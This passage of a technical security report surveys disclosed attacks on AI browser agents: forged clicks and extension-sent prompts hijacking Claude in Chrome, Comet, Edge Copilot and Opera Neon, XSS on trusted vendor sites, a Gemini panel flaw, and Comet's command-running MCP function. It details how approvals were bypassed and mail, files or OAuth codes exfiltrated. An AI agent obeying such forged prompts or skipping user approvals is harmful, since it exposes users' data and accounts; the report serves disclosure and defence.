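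The difference is smaller for some users, because a chatbot's site can have its own connections to other services. LayerX's Gemini test obtained mail and files that way, without any browser agent. Many services can connect to Claude too, and an extension that types into the chat on claude.ai could presumably use those connections. For someone who had already connected Gmail and Drive, ClaudeBleed added less than it appears to in the videos. However, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* promotes the extension for tools that have no such connection, such as internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals. A script confined to claude.ai can reach these only through the extension, and they may well hold a company's most sensitive records.

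### Nine preset tasks and a forged click

Anthropic soon stopped the extension from accepting free-text requests from outsiders. They could now send only the name of one of nine tasks, whose prompts Anthropic had written into the extension. LayerX had used its own instructions against version 1.0.70, so the restriction probably arrived in one of the next two versions. Manifold Security examined version 1.0.72 and sent Anthropic two reports about it on May 21.

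The Hacker News (2026) gives the fullest account of both. Three of the nine tasks are practice exercises for new users, and three operate the delivery service DoorDash, the sales software Salesforce and the property site Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc with its comments, and calendar. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, one task finds promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links, and another can modify sales leads in Salesforce.

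A user starts one of these tasks by clicking a button on claude.ai. One of the extension's content scripts detects the click and tells the extension to open the side panel with the matching prompt. Browsers mark every click event as coming from a person or a script, but the content script did not check this. Another extension with access to the page could therefore fake the click.

In this route, the message that opens the panel comes from Claude in Chrome's own content script, so the sender record is accurate and shows nothing wrong. The route does not use `externally_connectable`, so the forged click would have worked even if Anthropic had removed claude.ai from that manifest setting, as LayerX's proposal implied. The attacking extension does not need to run in the main world either, because all content scripts can change the page they share.

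Manifold demonstrated the trigger by running a short script in the browser's developer console on claude.ai, and the log showed that the extension had accepted a click marked as artificial. If the user has finished onboarding and kept browser control on, the Gmail task loads in the side panel. By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, but it runs immediately if "Act without asking" is on.

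Starting the task does not give the attacker the user's mail. Claude's answer appears in the side panel, which the attacker's script cannot read, and the attacker cannot add a request to send the answer elsewhere. To get data out, the attacker would need something more, perhaps an email with hidden instructions that Claude would read in the inbox. Neither account describes testing this combination. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 on the common CVSS severity scale in the default mode, and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on. The second score looks high for an attack that was shown only to start a task Anthropic had written.

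Manifold proposes a one-line fix that ignores artificial clicks. It would not stop an extension with the `debugger` permission, which can produce clicks that count as real, but such an extension can operate Gmail directly and does not need Claude. A script that can rearrange the page might also trick the user into clicking the real button. The fix would still stop the silent version of the attack without affecting ordinary users.

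Manifold's second report found that the code that opens the side panel can start it with approvals already off, and that a warning banner appears only once the session is running. Anthropic uses this mode for scheduled tasks that the user has told Claude to run unattended. Manifold found no way for an outsider to trigger it directly, and presented it as a weakness that a later bug could expose. This suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic had by then closed LayerX's way around the approvals. Manifold recommends that the panel always start with approvals on.

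### Anthropic's replies and the state of each flaw

Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's reports the day after receiving them and then closed both. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem behind the forged click and "remains open pending a complete fix". It classified the second report as informational because only the extension sets the approval mode in that way.

The Hacker News found this hard to reconcile with later events. Anthropic had marked the internal report meant to cover the fix as resolved before June 9, but Manifold checked version 1.0.80 on July 7 and found the relevant code identical to that in 1.0.72. The Hacker News also unpacked 1.0.80, searched all 90 of its JavaScript files and confirmed both findings. Manifold's claims are therefore better supported than most in this field, where usually only the firm that found a flaw has tested it. As of July 14, Anthropic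 had not published a patch, an advisory or a public response. "Resolved" might mean that a fix was on its way, or that Anthropic had decided to accept the remaining risk.

| Version | Date | Who could instruct the agent from a web page | What they could send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the origin check | Until January 15, 2026 | A script on any claude.ai subdomain | Any prompt |
| With the origin check | From January 15, 2026 | A script on claude.ai itself | Any prompt |
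| 1.0.70 | May 6, 2026 | A script on claude.ai itself | Any prompt, with new approval steps before many actions |
| 1.0.72 to 1.0.80 | May to July 2026 | A script on claude.ai itself, through a forged click | One of nine preset tasks |

ShadowPrompt has been fixed on both sides. The original form of ClaudeBleed, in which the attacker chose the prompts, no longer works through the onboarding handler. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) observes that Anthropic had limited what could be requested but not who could request it. It advises users to turn off "Act without asking", remove extensions they do not trust, and consider disabling Claude in Chrome on machines that handle sensitive mail or documents.

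The July inspection appears to be the latest published check of the forged click, and Anthropic has changed the product substantially since. On August 26, 2026, it made the extension generally available on all paid plans. The announcement details defences against instructions hidden in web content but does not mention the findings of Koi, LayerX or Manifold.

Anthropic also changed the approval modes. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists "Manually approve", the new name for asking before each action, and "Skip all approvals", which replaces "Act without asking". In a new intermediate mode, "Automatically approve", a safety check reviews each action and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. This mode is the default in the newer side panel, which Anthropic has been introducing plan by plan.

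The new default matters for the forged click because, in July, the main barrier between a forged Gmail task and the user's inbox was a box that the user had to click. In the new mode, Claude may act without asking. Its safety check compares each action with the user's original request, but after a forged click the recorded request is the preset Gmail task, so reading the inbox matches it. The check also looks for signs of data theft, so it might well have stopped Claude from emailing a summary to a stranger, as in LayerX's test. Anthropic has not published results for either case. It reports success rates of zero to 0.3% for attacks on its newest models with all safeguards on, but those rates come from tests of hidden text in web content, where the user's request is genuine.

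Later disclosures suggest that a script on claude.ai still gets more trust than it should. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) names Claude in Chrome among five assistants that researchers manipulated from another extension. In November, Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that an extension in control of claude.ai could send commands to Claude's desktop program through a feature that Anthropic has decided to retire.

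## Edge Copilot, ChatGPT Atlas and the browser's internal messaging

Microsoft and OpenAI built their assistants into the browser itself, so commands to them travel over Mojo, the message system between Chromium's own processes, rather than passing through an extension's `externally_connectable` list. Ordinary websites cannot use Mojo to control the browser, but the chat interface in both products was a website, so each company had to give its chat site some access to Mojo. Brave avoided the problem by loading the interface of its assistant, Leo, from the browser's own files.

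### How a website gives orders to Edge

The Copilot sidebar that Yashar and Shelev examined in Edge consists of two nested pages. The outer one is an internal browser page with Mojo connections to the functions that Microsoft selected for the sidebar. The inner one is the Copilot website, copilot.microsoft.com, in a frame. When the assistant needs something from the browser, such as the text of the open page, the website sends a request to the outer page using `postMessage`. The outer page checks the sender's origin and, if it is Copilot's, forwards the request over Mojo.

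This design is stricter than Comet's wildcard because a script injected through an XSS flaw on a neglected Microsoft subdomain would fail the origin check. The outer page can call only the browser functions that Microsoft has connected to it.

Edge's design still departs from the advice in Chromium's *chrome-untrusted:// FAQ*, which describes privileged internal pages as too powerful to process untrustworthy content. For example, they can use the camera and microphone without a permission prompt. Chromium offers a weaker type of internal page for such content, and tells developers to give it no power that an ordinary page would lack and to assume that anything sent to it could end up on the web. Edge sends the text of the user's open pages to a live website. The text has to leave the computer for a model on Microsoft's servers to summarise it, but Edge let the website control when it was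 requested.

### A simulated takeover of the Copilot site

Yashar and Shelev simulated an XSS flaw on copilot.microsoft.com because they didn't have a real one. They impersonated the domain, so that Edge treated a page from their own server as Copilot's. HTTPS normally prevents this, because browsers reject a server without a valid certificate for the domain. The tests therefore show what an attacker who controlled the site could do, but not that an attacker could gain that control.

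The internal page accepted the researchers' requests because they came from the right origin. The researchers opened google.com, which Copilot had declined to do in the chat, and made a direct tool call that returned the content of the page the user was viewing. They placed sensitive data in a private GitHub repository, captured it with this tool and sent it to their server. They also captured a configuration file containing credentials. A script could repeat the request every few milliseconds to track what the user was reading almost in real time.

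The site's code also listed a screenshot tool, but the study does not show it in use. The reading tool could read only the page the user was viewing. Together with the navigation tool, it could presumably have read any site where the user was signed in, though the user would have seen the browser change pages. Yashar and Shelev demonstrated the two tools separately and did not report reading cookies, saved passwords or local files through Edge.

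A stricter origin check would not help, since the list of allowed origins already contains only the site that needs access. Microsoft could disconnect the tools that the chat does not use. It could also have the browser release a page's text only after the user clicks something that the website cannot control.

### Real flaws in an earlier sidebar

In *Piloting Edge Copilot*, a 2024 talk at the CODE BLUE security conference, Kokatsu demonstrated attacks on an earlier version without simulating a takeover. Kokatsu had worked on Edge's security team and later moved to Google. The sidebar already had the same two-part design, with its inner page on edgeservices.bing.com. Both parts had such strict rules about which scripts could run that XSS seemed impossible to Kokatsu, who looked for weaknesses around them instead.

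Edge also gave private browser functions to www.bing.com, where Kokatsu found an XSS flaw. A script on Bing could use these functions to open any website and send Copilot a forged prompt. Copilot added the open site's text to the conversation, and the script could read it from the chat history. A privacy feature should have kept that text out of the history, but it relied on an AI model to recognise when a conversation concerned the page, and Kokatsu found a case it missed.

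The sidebar also inserted the titles of web pages into its own page as HTML without sanitizing them. Combined with the Bing flaw and a click by the user, this gave an attacker's page access to the camera and microphone. In a third attack, any website could load the sidebar's inner page in a frame and send Copilot a prompt on the user's behalf. Kokatsu used this to extract past conversations, although the user had to click a link in Copilot's answer to send them out.

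The slides do not describe Microsoft's fixes. These flaws do not prove that an attacker could take over copilot.microsoft.com in 2026, but they make the premise of the Varonis test more plausible, because Kokatsu got around a well-protected page by attacking a weaker site that Edge also trusted.

### Edge since the tests

Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes an opt-in preview of Edge's autonomous features, launched in October 2025. The preview was limited to the United States, according to Microsoft's *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025). Yashar and Shelev nevertheless wrote in April 2026 that, as far as they knew, the features were not yet enabled. Also in October 2025, Windows Latest (2025) found a "Browser Actions" switch in testing on the Copilot website that would give the site access to the user's Edge profile.

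The current consumer feature, Browse with Copilot, can click, type and navigate. Microsoft is introducing it to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States, and notes that Copilot is automatically signed in wherever the user is signed in. Companies got a limited preview of agentic browsing in May 2026, as Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) announced.

An attacker who controlled the Copilot site might therefore gain more today than in the Varonis test, if the same channel carries the new commands. Microsoft's safeguards would limit some of the damage. During a task, Copilot cannot access saved passwords, autofill data or the wallet, and it asks for the user's attention before it buys something or sends an email. Microsoft does not say whether these limits also apply to direct tool calls.

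According to a Microsoft troubleshooting guide, Copilot Chat uses two more internal pages from version 146, one of them of the weaker type that Chromium recommends. Their names suggest that they serve business accounts. The guide still lists the older internal page as required. It lists edgeservices.bing.com as the address for consumer accounts, whereas Yashar and Shelev found copilot.microsoft.com. The two sources may describe different versions or different steps in loading the sidebar.

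In 2026, Microsoft fixed several data leaks in Copilot Chat in Edge. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-33111* (2026) and *CVE-2026-47644* (2026) list two injection flaws from May and June, both with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Microsoft (2026) fixed a third leak, CVE-2026-58616, in August. The brief descriptions do not connect any of these leaks to Varonis's tests. The Varonis study does not include a reply from Microsoft, and Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly whether it changed the channel.

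### Atlas and its two programs

OpenAI released Atlas for Mac computers on October 21, 2025. The user saw a native application written in Swift, Apple's programming language, while a separate copy of Chromium ran without a window and loaded the web pages. OpenAI called this architecture OWL, for OpenAI Web Layer, with the application as the client and Chromium as the host. *How I "hacked" ChatGPT Atlas... and why it wasn't patched*, an independent researcher's analysis of the Atlas software on wts.dev, found the same division, including code that let the Swift application use Mojo.

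The researcher also found that a malicious program already on the computer could replace Chromium with its own host and then use permissions the user had given Atlas, such as microphone access. OpenAI decided not to patch this, in keeping with Chromium's threat model, which excludes local attacks.

In Atlas, OpenAI gave scripts on its own sites access to Mojo, which Chromium normally reserves for internal pages, so that ChatGPT's web interface could operate the browser. At first, every subdomain of chatgpt.com and openai.com had this access.

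### An OpenAI forum that could watch every tab

*Pwning OpenAI Atlas* describes how Pedhapati and sudi used this access from OpenAI's forum. A chat page on the forum listened for messages from other windows and opened any address it received, without checking the sender or the address. An attacker could supply a script in place of an address, as with Perplexity's logout page.

The listener worked only for signed-in visitors, but a login flaw in the forum let another site sign the visitor in, so the victim did not need to have used the forum before. Checking the message's origin and accepting only web addresses would have blocked the script.

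The script could call ten browser tools from the forum, which let it open, close and rearrange tabs, search the browsing history, add bookmarks and change preferences. None returned the text of a page. The most damaging was the one that listed the addresses of all open tabs, because an address can contain a secret.

When a user connects GitHub to ChatGPT, for example, GitHub sends the browser back to ChatGPT's site with a temporary code in the address. This is part of OAuth, a standard that lets one service access a user's account on another without the password. The researchers' script started such a connection while reading the tab list repeatedly for about 20 seconds, pausing ten milliseconds between reads. The code appeared in the listed addresses. According to Pedhapati and sudi, an attacker could use the code to access the victim's repositories. They say the technique also works for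 Reddit and Facebook sign-ins, but their demonstration covers only GitHub.

The same-origin policy should have hidden these addresses from the forum. An agent's tools can therefore be dangerous even if they cannot read pages, and the tab list itself needs protection. The listing could have left out everything in an address after the site's name, at least when the request did not come from the user.

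After their work on Comet, Pedhapati and sudi had hoped to start the agent and make it send out the victim's email, but they could not. They also failed to launch a program on the computer, because Atlas opened file addresses in a tab instead of passing them to macOS. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, the agent could not read saved passwords or download files, and users could run it signed out of their accounts. These limits did not protect against the tab-list attack, because the script called the tools without using the agent.

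### OpenAI's repair and its account of the flaw

OpenAI paid a $5,000 bounty and fixed the flaw in build 1.2025.288.15. The release notes list a higher build number on October 28, so the fix probably came within about a week of Atlas's launch. Hacktron published the details on December 2, 2025, and called the flaw critical. The firm now advertises a partnership with OpenAI to find vulnerabilities in its systems.

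OpenAI's description appeared seven months after the launch in a public vulnerability record, NIST's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that an XSS flaw on the forum gave access to privileged browser functions. But it mentioned only browsing-history information and the opening and closing of tabs, not the sign-in codes, and rated the severity medium, at 6.0 out of 10. The difference may partly reflect how the two sides judged the attack's difficulty, since OpenAI scored its complexity as high.

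The fix removed access for all openai.com sites but kept it for chatgpt.com and, through a wildcard, its subdomains. This blocked the forum and left fewer sites where an XSS flaw could do the same damage. Anthropic's later fix for ShadowPrompt went further and limited access to a single origin.

In the Varonis study, Yashar and Shelev wrote in April 2026 that an XSS flaw on an authorised openai.com subdomain would give direct access to Mojo, but according to OpenAI's record, the company had closed that route the previous year. They also described that access as command over the core of the browser engine, whereas Pedhapati and sudi, who had called the interface, found a more limited set of tools. The Varonis study includes no test of Atlas.

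OpenAI has since replaced Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9, 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app or Chrome extension. The Next Web (2026) reports that the desktop app has its own browser and that a second browser runs on OpenAI's servers. The repair to Atlas does not show how these products check who is sending them commands.

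### Brave Leo and the local interface

Brave ships Leo's interface with the browser, so an XSS flaw on a Brave website would not put an attacker's script into Leo. canalun (2025), in *The Tale of Leo*, found a privileged local page with an unprivileged one inside it. Both could run only scripts that came with the browser, and no website could load either in a frame.

This removes the remote XSS route, but Leo still has to process text from web pages and answers from a model, and a local interface that displayed them unsafely could also have an injection flaw. canalun tried and failed to pass malicious text off as the user's words. The one bug canalun reported was a crash when a model the user had connected replied in an unexpected format.

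The drawback for Brave is that new features and security fixes for the interface have to come in a browser update rather than a website update, and users who postpone it keep the old version. Microsoft can fix its Copilot site for everyone at once, but an attacker who took over that site could reach everyone just as quickly.

Yashar and Shelev described Leo as having no agentic capabilities, which is out of date. By May 5, 2026, Brave offered an experimental agent in all its release channels, for users who switch it on. The agent works in a separate browser profile with its own cookies and site data. An attacker who sent it a forged prompt would therefore not have access to the user's mail or bank account, unless the user had signed in to them in that profile. The agent also cannot summarise the user's mail until the user signs in there, which gives up part of that protection.

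## One extension against five AI assistants

In September 2026, the security company Forever Security reported that a single browser extension could take control of the AI assistants in five products: Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Claude in Chrome and the agentic browser Opera Neon. The researcher, Gal Weizman, called the work BragJack. It grew out of GlicJack, a Chrome flaw that Weizman had found in 2025 while working at Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Google fixed that flaw in January 2026.

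Hacktron's attacks on Comet and Atlas needed an XSS flaw on a website the assistant trusted, and Varonis had to simulate one to test Edge. An extension doesn't need such a flaw, because the browser lets it put code into other companies' pages. LayerX had used this ability against Claude in Chrome in April, and Weizman found the same weakness in assistants from four other vendors.

### A browser component that obeys one website

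According to The Hacker News, Forever Security found the same design in all five products. One part of the assistant, which Forever Security calls the "body", runs in the browser. Depending on the product, it can see the screen, open files, use the camera or operate web pages. The other part, the "brain", runs on the vendor's servers and decides what to do. Commands reach the body through one trusted website, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome or perplexity.ai for Comet.

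An attacker who controls the trusted page therefore controls the browser part of the assistant. The attacker can do this by running a script in the copy of the page open in the user's browser, without breaking into the vendor's servers.

Browsers normally give web pages fewer privileges than extensions, and extensions fewer than the browser itself. An extension may change a web page, but it may not send commands to the browser's privileged components or to another extension. The assistants undermined this separation by letting a page that extensions could change send commands to a component that extensions were not supposed to control.

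### What an ad blocker may do to a page

The BragJack extension needed two permissions: one to change the content of web pages and another, `declarativeNetRequest`, to change network traffic. Loupia (2026) points out in *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* that users usually grant both to ad blockers, so a request for them would hardly look suspicious.

An extension with the second permission gives the browser rules to apply to matching requests. A rule can block a request, which is how ad blockers stop ads from loading. It can also redirect the request to another address or change its headers, the instructions that accompany requests and responses. The extension can add rules after installation. DomainTools' *Hidden Threats of Dual-Function Malware Found in Chrome Extensions* describes a malicious extension that fetched new rules from its author's server, so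 the Chrome Web Store's review did not cover them.

The first permission lets an extension insert code into a page that the browser has loaded, while the second, network rules, lets it affect the files from which the browser builds the page. Anyone who can change those files can change which code runs. Network rules may therefore affect pages where an extension cannot insert a script directly, unless the browser exempts those pages from the rules.

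### The exemption that missed the Gemini panel

Google added Gemini to Chrome in September 2025. Clicking the Gemini icon opens a side panel, an internal browser page at chrome://glic. The panel loads the Gemini web app from gemini.google.com inside a WebView, a Chromium component that embeds one page in another. The user can also open the same app in an ordinary tab.

An extension with the right permissions is allowed to change the Gemini app when it is open in a tab. Unit 42 calls this trivial and says it gives the extension no special powers. Google had taken a similar position in 2025, when it told LayerX that an extension typing into Gemini's page was not a software vulnerability.

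In the panel, Chrome gives the app access to functions that can read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone. Chrome should have ignored extensions' network rules there, but it applied them, so an extension could run its own script in the panel and use those functions. Weizman said Chromium's developers had traced the error to WebView components, which "were forgotten" when the developers decided where to reject such rules (The Hacker News, March 2026).

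Weizman demonstrated four results to Google with an ordinary extension:

- It switched on the camera and microphone without asking the user.
- It reached files and directories on the computer.
- It took screenshots of tabs showing any site that uses HTTPS.
- It turned the panel into a phishing page, which a user might trust because the panel is part of Chrome.

The user only had to open Gemini. The script could call the panel's functions directly, so the model had no opportunity to refuse.

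The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2026-0628. In *CVE-2026-0628* (2026), Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the flaw as Weizman does. An attacker who persuaded a user to install a malicious extension could inject scripts into a privileged page. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10, and Chromium rated it "High".

Google reproduced the attack and fixed the flaw in Chrome 143.0.7499.192, released on January 6, 2026. Unit 42 dates its report to October 23, 2025, which means the fix took about eleven weeks. TechRepublic's *Google Chrome Pushes Critical Security Update for 3B Users* (2026) dates the report to November 23, which would make it about six. The "3B users" in that title exaggerates the exposure, because the demonstrated attack required both the Gemini panel and a malicious extension.

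### What the extension could do in each product

The Hacker News published Forever Security's comparison of the five products. "Yes" means that the researchers reported the capability for an attacker.

| Product | Agent control | Local files | Browsing history | Screenshots | Camera and microphone | Browser profile | Bounty | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | $7,000 | CVE-2026-0628 |
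| Comet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | $7,000 | None |
| Edge | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | $5,000 | CVE-2026-55945 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | $900 | None |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | $600 | None |

Forever Security also lists all five attacks as needing no clicks. This seems not to count opening the assistant, since the user had to open Gemini in the Chrome test, and The Hacker News mentions a single click. The difference matters little in practice, because someone who uses an assistant will open it sooner or later.

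Weizman controlled the agent in every product except Chrome. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) calls the technique "Prompt Forcing". The extension sends the agent a forged prompt, as LayerX did with Claude in Chrome. The prompt contains the agent's complete instructions, so the extension doesn't have to hide text in a page and hope that the model follows it. In one demonstration, the agent summarised the user's email and sent the summary to the attacker.

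The "No" for agent control in Chrome may only reflect the date of the test. Weizman reported the flaw within about two months of Gemini's launch in Chrome, when the panel may not have had an agent to control. The result doesn't show that the current version would resist a forged prompt if an attacker reached the panel another way.

The table's other entries also need careful reading. For example, Claude in Chrome takes screenshots for its own use, but a script on claude.ai can't collect them. In LayerX's tests, the attacker had to tell Claude to email the data or share a file. The table also has no column for the text of open pages, which Yashar and Shelev obtained from Edge when they simulated a takeover of the Copilot site.

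### Why Comet lost most

The researchers considered Comet the worst case. Perplexity had designed the whole browser around AI and given its agent broad powers, so a hijacked agent could read any file on the computer and list the sites the user had visited.

Hacktron's earlier work on Comet helps explain the result. Comet's extension gave Perplexity's website tools to take screenshots, read page text and search the browsing history. The extension returned the output to the requesting page, so a script on that page could collect it without involving the model. Claude in Chrome let its website start tasks but did not return the answers to the page.

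Chrome's browsing history may have been exposed despite the "No" listed for it. A browser profile normally means the folder where the browser stores a user's data, which in Chromium browsers includes the history. If Forever Security used the term this way, an attacker who could copy the profile from Chrome might also have obtained the history. The "No" would then mean only that the Gemini panel had no separate function for reading it.

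Other researchers had already read local files through Comet. Yashar and Shelev used Comet's content-reading tool. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that used hidden instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent browsed the computer's directories, opened sensitive files and leaked their contents.

A better check on who is sending commands would not have stopped the calendar attack, because the real user asked the assistant to accept the meeting. Perplexity could protect against all three attacks by preventing every part of the assistant from opening files the user has not selected, and most tasks on websites would still work.

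### How much the extension already had

An ad blocker can usually access almost every site. For a malicious extension with the same access, the attack in the email demonstration would mainly add convenience rather than further access, because the attacker could write one instruction in ordinary language instead of separate code for each site.

Permission to change web pages does not normally give an extension access to local files, the camera or the microphone. An extension that runs on every site can record visits after the user installs it, but it needs another permission to see earlier browsing history. The results for Chrome and Comet were therefore serious even if the extension could already read every website.

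For Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, how much an attacker gains depends on which sites the extension could access. The gain would be large if the extension were confined to the assistant's own site, as in ClaudeBleed.

The bounties mostly fit this distinction. Google and Perplexity each paid $7,000 for attacks that reached local files, while Opera paid $900 and Anthropic $600 for attacks that gave control of the agent. Microsoft's $5,000 looks high for an attack that Forever Security lists as giving only control of the agent. Companies set their own rates, so the amounts are only a rough guide to severity.

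### What Microsoft fixed in Edge

Microsoft's description of the Edge flaw is hard to reconcile with BragJack. Microsoft (2026) credits Weizman with CVE-2026-55945 and says the flaw could expose file contents, whereas Forever Security reports in its table that the attack on Edge could not read local files. The bounty would be easier to understand if the flaw could expose file contents, as Microsoft says.

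The two also disagree about how the attack works. Microsoft classifies the flaw as a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two operations. It says an attacker would have to create deceptive or invisible form elements and get the user to tap twice. The advisory doesn't mention Copilot, extensions or control of an agent. It also contradicts itself, since its technical score indicates that no user interaction is needed.

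Microsoft gave the flaw 4.2 out of 10, less than half the score for Chrome's flaw. It rated the attack as difficult and the possible losses of confidentiality and integrity as low. If the attack were easy and both losses were high, the same formula would give 8.4. The score depends heavily on whether Microsoft was assessing full control of the agent or a leak that needs two well-timed taps.

A second Microsoft advisory, for CVE-2026-58616, also credits Weizman and does name Copilot Chat. It describes the same invisible form elements and two taps, and adds that the taps activate autofill, which completes forms with saved details. The repetition suggests that Microsoft may have reused text from another advisory. If so, neither description can be relied on to show what Weizman found. Microsoft fixed this flaw on August 28 in version 152.0.4191.53 but did not connect it to BragJack.

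Edge had received Google's repair for GlicJack in January. Windows Report's *New Microsoft Edge Update Addresses Major Security Issue* (2026) gives the version as 143.0.3650.139. Edge still needed a separate fix in July, which suggests that Google's repair did not cover the problem there. This may be because Edge's sidebar loaded the Copilot website in a frame, while Google's mistake concerned WebView.

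### Which findings are confirmed and which products are fixed

GlicJack has the strongest confirmation because Google reproduced it and the public description covers both the malicious extension and the privileged page. Microsoft has confirmed that Weizman found a flaw in Edge and that version 150.0.4078.48 fixes it, but not that an extension could control Copilot.

The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome have no CVE and rest on Forever Security's account. The bounties suggest all three vendors accepted that there was a problem, but they don't show that the vendors agreed with every claimed effect or have fixed the flaws. Perplexity can update Comet's extensions from its own server, so the lack of a CVE doesn't mean Comet is still vulnerable.

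Coverage in the days after the disclosure named only Chrome and Edge as fixed. Trent wrote on September 20 that Google and Microsoft had released patches and mentioned only bounties for the other vendors. Two days later, the Japanese software site 窓の杜 also listed only those two as fixed in the headline of its article *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (2026).

Forever Security only demonstrated the attacks, and The Hacker News reported no real ones. Microsoft recorded no exploitation of either Edge flaw. All five attacks required the malicious extension to be running already in the user's browser, so removing unfamiliar extensions reduces the risk even where it is unclear whether the flaw has been fixed.

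Not all the vendors can make the same fixes. Google could protect the Gemini panel and still let extensions change the Gemini website in a tab, because only the panel had special privileges. Perplexity and Opera also control their own browsers, so they could block other extensions from the pages that send commands to their assistants, as Chrome already does for the Chrome Web Store. This would have little downside, though ad blockers and password managers would stop working on those pages.

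Anthropic cannot do the same for Claude in Chrome, because the browser belongs to another company and one extension cannot block another from claude.ai. Anthropic can stop Claude in Chrome from taking commands from the website, or limit what a command can do before the user confirms it in the extension's side panel. Brave's Leo largely avoids the problem, because its interface is not a website that another extension could change.

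## Web pages that could run commands on the computer

Two flaws, one in Perplexity's Comet and one in Anthropic's Claude Dispatch, made it possible for web pages to start programs on the user's computer. The attacks shown by Varonis and Forever Security reached files on the disk but didn't start a program. A program that runs outside the browser's sandbox normally has the same rights as the user, so it can read every file the user can read, encrypt or delete those files, and install software that keeps running after the browser closes. Perplexity fixed the Comet flaw in November 2025. Anthropic plans to end the Claude Dispatch flaw by switching the feature off, starting on December 7, 2026.

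### Why Comet could start local programs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a calendar search, and describes them in a format that any compatible AI application can use. The model picks a tool, and the application sends the request to the server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* mentions three servers that let Claude, running in Anthropic's desktop program, use Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes.

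An MCP server can be remote, which an application reaches over the internet, or local, which runs on the user's computer. Comet at first supported only remote servers. In September 2025, TestingCatalog's *Perplexity Comet to get local MCPs unlocking file access and app control* reported that Perplexity was about to add local ones, so that the assistant could work with desktop programs and files as well as tabs.

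An application usually has to start a local MCP server itself by running a command. It cannot easily check whether the command actually starts an MCP server, so a function for adding local servers can also run any other program.

The browser-security vendor SquareX found a function in Comet that could run commands on the user's computer, and published its research on November 19, 2025. According to SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, Comet's built-in agent extension could call the function without the user's explicit permission. The extension accepted messages from perplexity.ai subdomains, as Hacktron had found in August, so a script on one of those sites could potentially start programs on the computer. Perplexity's documentation explained the function's purpose but not that the extension had permanent access to it, according to SiliconANGLE's *SquareX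 warns hidden API in Perplexity’s Comet browser enables full device takeover* (2025).

Hacktron had tried and failed to run its own program through Comet in August. The function may not have existed yet, since local MCP support was still upcoming in September.

### What native messaging would have required

SquareX researcher Kabilan Sakthivel told SiliconANGLE that traditional browsers require "explicit registry entries and user consent" before an extension can reach the local system. He is right about the registry entries. Native messaging requires registration, so an approved extension can start only the registered program. In Comet, the caller supplied the command, so an attacker could have started any program the user could.

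The second part overstates the protection in traditional browsers, because an installer can register a program without asking the user. According to eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns*, the researcher Alexander Hanff found that Claude Desktop had added registration files for several Chromium-based browsers, including some that were not on the computer. The files approved three extension IDs in advance. Hanff had never installed a Claude extension, according to That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*. The main protection in native messaging is therefore that an extension can run only a registered program, a limit that Comet's function lacked.

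### The ransomware demonstration

SquareX's video shows Comet starting WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. The researchers first turned on the browser's developer mode and sideloaded an extension, installing it by hand instead of from a store. The sideloaded extension carried the ID of Comet's built-in analytics extension and received its privileges. It then put a script into a perplexity.ai page. The script passed a command to the agent extension, which ran it through the MCP function as a direct tool call.

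The precondition greatly weakens the demonstration. Anyone able to turn on developer mode and sideload an extension on the victim's computer can usually start ransomware there without Comet. A remote attacker would have to talk the user through both steps. The video shows how powerful the function was but does not show an outsider gaining access to it.

Nishant Sharma, SquareX's head of security research, told Help Net Security that real attackers would more likely use XSS or intercept network traffic, since both need less from the user. SquareX did not demonstrate either. The XSS route is plausible given Hacktron's attack three months earlier. Interception is harder because HTTPS protects the connection to the site. An ordinary extension with access to perplexity.ai might also have been enough, since Forever Security later hijacked Comet's assistant from another extension.

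### Perplexity's reply and the question of consent

Perplexity objected that the video shows a person turning on developer mode and doing what SquareX blamed on Comet's agent. Sharma answered that SquareX had never accused Comet of sideloading the extension. The researchers had sideloaded it themselves to show the misuse without breaking into Perplexity's systems.

The more important disagreement was about consent. Perplexity told Help Net Security that it was "categorically false" that Comet did not obtain users' consent. The company said users set up local MCP servers themselves, specify the exact command and confirm any further commands. Sharma replied that the researchers had not installed a local server, specified a command or given additional consent. Sharma also said that the attack had worked on every Comet installation on macOS and Windows, and that researchers outside SquareX had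 reproduced it.

These accounts could both be true if Comet asked for consent in its settings but the underlying function did not check for it. Someone adding a server through the settings would then see every prompt, while a script that called the function directly would bypass them all. This explanation is an inference from the two sides' statements.

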